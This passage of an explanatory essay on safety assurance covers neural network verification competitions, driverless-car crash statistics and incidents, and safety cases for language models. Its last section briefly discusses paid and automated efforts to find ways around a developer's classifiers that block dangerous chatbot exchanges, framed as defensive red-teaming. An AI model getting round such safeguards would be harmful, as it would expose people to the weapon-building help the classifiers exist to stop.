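To prove the bound of 2, the tool has to branch. Suppose it splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, it contributes 0, and the line for the second neuron gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this branch needs no further split. If the first neuron is active, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits on the second neuron and gets 2 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network the saving can be very large, especially since a neuron that is active throughout the region needs no split. If time runs out before the proof is complete, the tool reports the result as unknown.

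Newer tools adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and use graphics processors to work on thousands of cases at once. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team at the University of Illinois. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the graphics processor's memory, which has to hold these slopes for every neuron, often limits it.

### From adversarial examples to ACAS Xu

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, such as the slightly altered picture of a school bus that AlexNet labeled an ostrich. This gave researchers a property to prove, called local robustness. A network is robust around a picture if changing any or all of the pixel values by up to a chosen amount never changes the network's label. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often allow a change of only 1 or 2.

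In 2017, Katz and colleagues worked on networks for aircraft instead of pictures. Their tool, Reluplex, extended a standard method for solving linear constraints to handle ReLUs, and split a neuron into two cases only when it had to. They applied it to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs described the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs scored the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

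The researchers wrote ten properties, including one that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could write such rules because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

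The competition still uses these networks. Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems, and in 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47, so some of the networks violate the properties. The winner needed only about two seconds for many of the problems.

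### Randomized smoothing

Researchers who wanted guarantees for much larger networks turned to statistics. In randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, a computer adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, which is more than one half. Then the vote gives the same label for every picture within a distance of

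r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then r = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread a distance of 0.58 evenly across them could change each value by only 0.0015, which is less than half a level on the scale from 0 to 255.

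The method doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works at any size as long as there is enough computing power to run the network thousands of times per picture. But its guarantee covers the vote, not the network alone, and the noise usually makes the labels less accurate. The guarantee can also be wrong, because p is estimated from a sample. Researchers commonly accept a 0.1 percent chance of that, which is a million times the 10⁻⁹ that aviation engineers aim for per hour. Taking more samples increases the guaranteed distance only slowly. By the 3/T rule, even 100,000 unanimous votes show only that p is at least 0.99997, which gives a distance of about 4σ.

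### What the competition measures

Researchers have held the competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. Teams propose sets of problems, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the regular track had 16 sets that year and that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, the most of any tool. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 percent, across 24 sets. The table gives its results on some of the 2026 sets.

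| Problem set | Parameters in the largest network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

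The 94 percent doesn't measure how many real problems the tools could solve, because the teams vote on which sets count and many of the problems are easy. A simple tool that the organisers included as a baseline solved 46 percent. Results also varied widely between sets. In the traffic-sign set, which comes closest to what a car needs, no tool proved any property, although two of the three networks read more than 95 percent of German signs correctly. Most of those properties were false because the networks were not robust, so a better verifier could not have proved them.

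Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One set in the 2026 competition uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When pixel values could change by 2 levels out of 255, a network labelled 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66.0 percent. When they could change by 8 levels, the figures for a similar network fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even these networks are hard to verify. The winning tool solved only 38 of the 60 problems in the set, though the set's proposer had deliberately included many difficult ones.

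The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification is "orders of magnitude behind current state-of-the-art perception models". It relied on the 2023 competition, pointed out that researchers test their methods on small pictures, and named VGG-16 as a network whose size made verification difficult. The winning tool has since proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, so on parameter count alone the judgement is partly out of date. But VGG-16 dates from 2014, 18 problems are very few, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The judgement still fits newer designs. The two picture classifiers in the competition's vision transformer set have at most 76,000 parameters, while the smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers has 86 million.

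Research budgets and toolmakers provide most of the money for this work. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026, and funders of the underlying research include the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation. RATP, by contrast, paid for the B tools because it was about to run trains that depended on them.

### Wrong answers from the verifiers

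Verifiers are programs and can have bugs themselves. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. The worst tool had 955 incorrect answers, largely because of a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, in a set that its own team had designed to expose verifiers' errors by hiding counterexamples from ordinary attacks. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

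These counts probably miss some errors. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can show that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, they credited a tool called ACT with proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's perfect score is hard to believe, because it solved only 6 of 180 problems in a set of simpler networks and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. But the team that proposed the vision transformer problems had removed the pictures for which it could find a counterexample, and warns that the remaining problems may not expose unsound tools.

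Rounding causes a different kind of error. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not another, because processors round intermediate results differently. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones. Hoare's triple about x + 1 had the same gap between model and machine. The 2026 rules make scoring repeatable by specifying one reference computer set-up for checking counterexamples, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

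Some proof assistants produce proofs that a small separate program can check. The competition does not yet require this of verifiers, though its organisers call it a longer-term goal.

### Transformers and language models

The transformer, the design behind current language models, is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network because it multiplies values that depend on the input by each other. It does this in its attention layers, which work out how strongly each word bears on the others. The network in the two-neuron example multiplied its inputs only by fixed numbers.

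*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines two linear upper bounds on a product into a tighter one. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is at most q − k + 1. This bound is exact at q = −1 and k = 1, where it gives −1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is again −1. Another upper bound, k − q + 1, is exact at the second point and loose at the first. The method uses the smaller of the two bounds at each point. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so existing methods for ReLUs can handle the combined bound. This gave more precise results than the earlier method on most of their 1,400 test problems. The models tested were small and only classified text as positive or negative, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao describe transformer verification as still "at a very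 early stage".

Some researchers prove properties of the parts of a language model around or inside the transformer. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns chatbots, including whether a filter detects that a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The region to verify is the smallest box that contains the lists for several paraphrases of a sentence. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

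*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied verifiers to the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A stand-in's neurons have readable labels, such as "pathogen", but the labels are useful only if the stand-in behaves like the layer it represents. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a stand-in could differ from its layer when somebody replaced words with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in cut its limit by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active labels would survive the synonym replacements. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

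Another approach is to change the model until somebody can prove something about it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing a GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short program. The proofs cover 1,280 prompts and do not apply to the original GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for parts of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and finds that regions built from real paraphrases can reveal differences that a simple ball around each sentence does not.

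All this work concerns models far smaller than those now in use, and none of it removes the National Academies committee's doubts about verifying general-purpose models.

### "This image contains a pedestrian"

Even if verifiers became fast enough for any network, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. The National Academies committee asks "how would one specify that there is a car in an image", and nobody has a good answer. A pedestrian can be near or far, in a raincoat or half hidden by a van, and no formula over pixel values separates all pictures that contain a pedestrian from those that don't.

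Researchers prove robustness largely because they can state it precisely. A person labels one picture "pedestrian", and the tool proves that the network gives the same label to nearly identical pictures. This has some value because the network's safety depends on it behaving sensibly between its training examples, and the proof confirms that it does in a small region around one example. The proof also rules out attacks that change the picture very slightly. But if the pedestrian takes a step, many pixels change by far more than the 1 or 2 levels covered, and the proof no longer applies. Robustness also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every picture would be perfectly robust.

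The difficulty comes from the task and would remain even if a programmer wrote the recogniser by hand. Engineers use machine learning for such tasks largely because nobody can write the rules. This weakens the comparison with early software, whose programmers could have written better specifications.

Some learned components have partial specifications. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties include requirements that the estimate move in the expected direction as a sensor reading rises and that certain readings lead to an estimate within a given range. Several tools settled all 62 problems. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical measurements, so engineers can say what should follow from them.

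### Replies to the missing specification

One reply is to describe natural changes to a picture instead of arbitrary ones. A VNN-COMP benchmark called MetaRoom covers the pixel values a camera could record if it moved slightly inside a room. The winning tool proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The committee suggests that a second network could learn from data the changes that geometry does not capture, such as weather. A VNN-COMP set shows how this could work for a car. Its developers trained a generator to draw the view from a car with another vehicle a given distance ahead. The generator takes the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one large network with five inputs. Because the true distance is one of the inputs,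 engineers can specify that the estimate must stay close to it. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples for 12.

The proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw. If it never draws a vehicle in fog, the proof does not apply to vehicles in fog, and nobody can prove that the generator covers everything a real camera will record. Engineers must now validate the generator as a model of the world instead of specifying a vehicle. They can at least test that model against real photographs, whereas they had no way to begin writing the original specification.

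Another reply is to specify the whole system, since "the car must not hit anybody" is much easier to state than "this image contains a pedestrian". Tools can prove such rules for systems whose sensors already supply positions and speeds. One VNN-COMP set combines a controller with a model of the machine it controls, and the task is to prove that a machine that starts in a safe state will stay in one. This property is an invariant, like the one for the trains on line 14. The winning tool settled all 12 problems, though the networks had only a few thousand parameters.

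When a system uses a camera, engineers can work backwards from the rule for the whole system to what the network must do. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres, so the network must report a pedestrian while the car is still at least 35 metres away. Suppose the camera can first make out a pedestrian at 60 metres and takes ten pictures a second. The camera will take about 12 pictures before the car is 35 metres away, and the network has to recognise the pedestrian in only one of them. Engineers could use ordinary mechanics and program proof to show that the car stops in time if the network does so.

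They could not prove that it will happen. If the network missed 3 percent of pedestrians and its errors were independent, it would miss all 12 pictures about five times in 10¹⁹. But the 12 pictures show the same person in the same light, so a network that misses the first may well miss them all, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Engineers would have to test the network on real roads to find out how often that happens.

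## Driverless cars: safety argued from miles driven

Driverless taxis are the first mass deployment of machine learning in a role where an error can kill. Engineers cannot prove that a car's neural network will recognise every pedestrian, but they can count how often the cars crash, and the public case for their safety depends mostly on such counts. Waymo, the largest operator and part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

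In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Navlab, a self-driving van that carried its own racks of computers. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich was equipping a Mercedes van to drive itself at about the same time. In 1989 a small neural network called ALVINN steered Navlab using camera pictures. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020. It therefore took 32 years to get from the first research vans to paid rides, and 34 years to get to driverless rides for the general public.

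### What goes into the argument

A company first defines the car's operational domain. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, so they need no human supervision but work only under certain conditions. In California the domain includes an official map, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve any expansion of it.

Engineers then list situations that the car could meet within the domain, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They vary features such as the car's speed, the distance and the light. Ten values for each of eight features make 100 million versions of one scenario, so most of the testing happens in simulation. Waymo compares the results with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software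 avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, because a simulated pedestrian does only what a programmer or a data set has provided for.

Runtime checks operate while the car is driving. For example, a simple conventional program can compare the planned path with distances measured by laser and brake if something is in the way, however the network has classified it. Adding radar to cameras also helps, because low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar. The two are therefore less likely to fail together than a dozen successive pictures from one camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents combining different kinds of sensor as indispensable and cameras alone as insufficient.

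Companies also release their cars in stages. Waymo's first driverless tests in California were restricted to parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, and the company planned to expand as it gained confidence, as Automotive Fleet reported. The state requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their cars. Under rules approved in April 2026, each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the 3/T rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the car has fewer than about 60 such crashes per million miles. That is about 16 times the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, so the requirement can rule out only very unsafe systems.

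A safety case combines all this evidence. Waymo decides whether to release new software based on its safety case and related internal procedures, and afterwards uses crash statistics to check whether those procedures worked. Outsiders can check the statistics much more easily than the safety case.

### Four standards

| Standard | Published | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011, revised 2018 | Methods for preventing harm from faults in a car's electronics and software, with four assurance levels, A to D |
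| ISO 21448 | 2019 as a provisional document, 2022 as a full standard | Methods for dealing with harm when nothing is faulty but the design is not good enough for the situation |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | A safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Requirements for machine-learning components, including their data and training |

ISO 26262 covers the hazard created if a wire to the camera breaks. The standard sets the assurance level by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. For most cars the last factor depends mainly on the driver, but a driverless car has no driver.

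ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers must make the known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones, partly by driving until they find few new ones.

UL 4600 lists subjects that the safety case has to cover, but it does not prescribe particular tests or an acceptable failure rate. It also requires an independent assessment, and the company must track whether its assumptions hold once the cars are in service. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses questions about the learned component itself, such as what the training data must contain and how engineers know that it does.

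ISO/PAS 8800 came out four years after the public could first ride in driverless cars. In aviation, the standard is supposed to come first. American law allows the cars to come first because car makers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, and those rules do not require any of the four standards.

### Koopman's objection to the V-model

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks machine learning doesn't fit the V-model that ISO 26262 relies on. He and Michael Wagner argued this in a 2016 paper on testing autonomous vehicles. The V-model matches every requirement, however detailed, with a test. For example, the requirement that a car stop for pedestrians might lead to more detailed requirements about how far away a sensor must detect an object of a certain size.

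Engineers train a network on pictures instead of writing detailed requirements, and the network has no readable design for reviewers to check. They can test it on other pictures, but these usually come from the same collection. If the collection contains nobody in a wheelchair, the network will not learn to recognise wheelchair users and the test will not reveal the gap. Because retraining can change how the network behaves on any picture, engineers may have to repeat all their tests after a small correction.

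This objection is strong against treating a network as an ordinary component, but weaker against using the V-model for the whole car, because engineers can still test on a track a requirement such as "the car must stop for pedestrians". ISO/PAS 8800 tries to restore some of the missing intermediate steps with requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of pictures of wheelchair users at night. But engineers can write such requirements only for conditions they have thought of.

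To get around the problem, Koopman and Wagner suggested having a separate conventional program, developed under the V-model, check the actions a network proposes and block any that are unsafe. This works well for rules such as a speed limit, but less well for avoiding pedestrians, because the checking program must also locate the pedestrians, which may require a network.

### How many miles would be enough?

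If engineers cannot show from the design that a car is safe, they might show it by driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to drive. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/T rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

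That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

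The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, and confirming that a fleet had 5 percent fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, companies could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, thinks this analysis leaves out too much, because engineers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. It is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the confidence they already have. Counting that earlier confidence can reduce the distance required, but only if it is justified, and Koopman objects that the usual grounds for it are missing.

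### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 percent fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. A count of 183 might vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so chance cannot explain the difference.

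The comparison could be unfair because Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, while human drivers often don't report their crashes. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

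Waymo also adjusts for location. It takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because the human crash rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the rate for Phoenix. For both its own cars and human drivers, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because the average human crash involves 1.8 vehicles and the total mileage includes the miles each of them drove. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

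*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. It used a different method on about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers (64 in total) and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

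The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study that also apply to Waymo's own analysis. Both studies exclude freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Waymo addresses the second limit by counting crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. There were also 82 percent fewer of these crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

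Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old ones and some are drunk. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's injury claims were 90 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in the comparison with all cars. No comparable data exist for sober drivers alone. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on these city streets, but it does not establish how they compare with a careful driver.

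Waymo accepts, however, that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault. With a single death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

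The figures for serious injuries are encouraging, at about three crashes for driverless cars against 58 for human drivers. If the same share of serious crashes is fatal for both, deaths should be rarer too. But that share might differ, because a computer does not drive drunk and may make mistakes that no human would.

### New software and old miles

All these totals combine many versions of the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that safety researchers often group different products together. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the technology's effect so far, but less so for predicting what the next version will do.

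If a fleet drove 16 million miles between major releases, the new version would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and about 60 at the human rate. The company would therefore soon notice if the software had become as dangerous as a human driver. It could not rely on deaths for that warning, because a version as deadly as the average human driver would have an 84 percent chance of covering the 16 million miles without a death.

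### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres away from her, roughly three times the distance it needed to stop.

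The software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before acting, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms.

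The learned classifier was unreliable, but ordinary design decisions made its errors fatal. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17.

The last safeguard was an employee at the wheel, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators poorly, and attributed both failings to an inadequate safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two employees in each car to one.

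### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to clear the road after a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

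Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the car had lost track of the person it had just hit. As with the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, the software followed a rule that did not fit the situation.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the next month. A company that uses crash reports to argue that its cars are safe needs people to trust those reports, and Cruise lost that trust sooner than statistics could have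 refuted its argument.

### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". According to The American Bazaar (2026), this was Waymo's sixth recall, after others over flooded roads, school buses, and collisions with chains and gates.

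Despite the correction, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in November, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company from California's freeways from November 11. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the cars had repeated the behaviour after the earlier restrictions and repairs, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The company told Paoletto (2026) that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

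This does not contradict the 82 percent figure, which covers only city streets. When a company extends the operational domain, it has little driving evidence about the new part, however many miles it has driven in the old one. The regulator also acted before the hazard had injured anyone. That decision could be supported by the ordinary engineering judgement that cars should not drive at speed among road workers, but not by a crash rate.

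### Did haste cause the failures?

No official finding in these three cases lists a rush to market as a cause. The NTSB blamed Uber's safety culture and also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. The DMV cited unsafe cars and misrepresentation at Cruise, and repeated entries into construction zones at Waymo.

This is weak evidence that commercial pressure was absent. A congressional committee found such pressure in the case of the 737 MAX, but it had obtained internal documents about schedules and costs. The bodies that dealt with the driverless cars were mainly asking what had gone wrong and whether the cars could stay on the road. A company in a hurry might remove the second employee, as Uber did, but so might a company that wanted to save money or trusted the software too much.

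### A different route to confidence

Driverless cars only partly meet Mary Shaw's test for engineering, which is whether professionals can analyse a product before they build it. Engineers can analyse the brakes and much of the conventional software in advance, but they learn how well the whole car drives mainly by watching it. This is closer to a clinical trial, in which doctors give a drug to a few people, then to more, and withdraw it if it harms too many.

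The advantage of this approach over the older one is that Waymo and IIHS have measured the outcome people care about, whereas aviation regulators approved software without ever measuring how often it failed. Measuring it was possible because injury crashes are common enough to count, each harms only a few people, and they can be compared with the rate for human drivers. Failures of a reactor's shutdown system have none of these properties, so nobody could responsibly gain confidence in one this way.

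This argument also requires public data on both crashes and miles driven. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other competitor.

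## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Waymo can judge the safety of its cars by counting crashes, but language model developers need to assess the risk of the worst harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, before any occur. Many developers and governments have therefore turned to the safety case, a method from Britain's nuclear industry.

### From reactors to oil platforms

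Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the safety case to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The nuclear regulator, ONR, still assesses safety cases for sites licensed under that act, and sometimes for new reactor designs before it grants a licence.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after a disaster, when the method was already 23 years old. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The official inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and operators had until November 30, 1995 to get each safety case approved or close the installation (Knott, 1995, *watching the world U.K. safety cases*).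 They finished that month, seven years after the explosion (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

A safety case can also be wrong. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met a hot pipe. The official review, which Haddon-Cave led, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

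### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no passenger will fall from a moving train". Engineers split it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. For the door interlock, one smaller claim is that the program keeps the doors locked whenever the speed reading is above zero, and the evidence is a test of all 131,072 combinations. Another claim is that the speed sensor is accurate. The safety case also includes an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

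Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) describes a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are true. Reviewers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument, and the developer must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the interlock, one defeater would be that a coat can catch in a closed door.

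Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, a developer who ran the MC/DC tests and found no errors still needs a theory of testing to conclude that the program contains no unreachable code.

### Can the model help build a weapon?

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and claims that the chatbot cannot give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A simple safety case might look like this.

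| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which tasks a weapon-builder would need help with | Specialists' judgement | The specialists may have missed a task |
| The test questions represent those tasks | Comparison with real laboratory work | Answering a question is different from helping somebody do the work |
| The model gave no useful answers in the tests | 300 attempts, all unsuccessful | The testers may have lacked skill or time |
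| Nobody else will get useful answers | The three claims above | Other users may be more skilled and can try more often |

The last step is the weakest, because it infers what nobody can do from what some testers failed to do. By the 3/T rule, 300 failures show only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1 percent. If the chance were 1 percent and attempts were independent, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule also assumes that users resemble the testers, and a determined attacker may be better than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby think such black-box testing gives very low confidence.

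Once a model is capable enough to help someone cause harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable and has to show that safeguards will stop it. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to do the same job, and concluded that the system had met the goal of matching or exceeding all the participants combined in bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026. This is much better evidence than 300 attempts by a few testers, but the last step of the argument is still weak because nobody knows how many ways around the classifiers remain.

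### What developers have published

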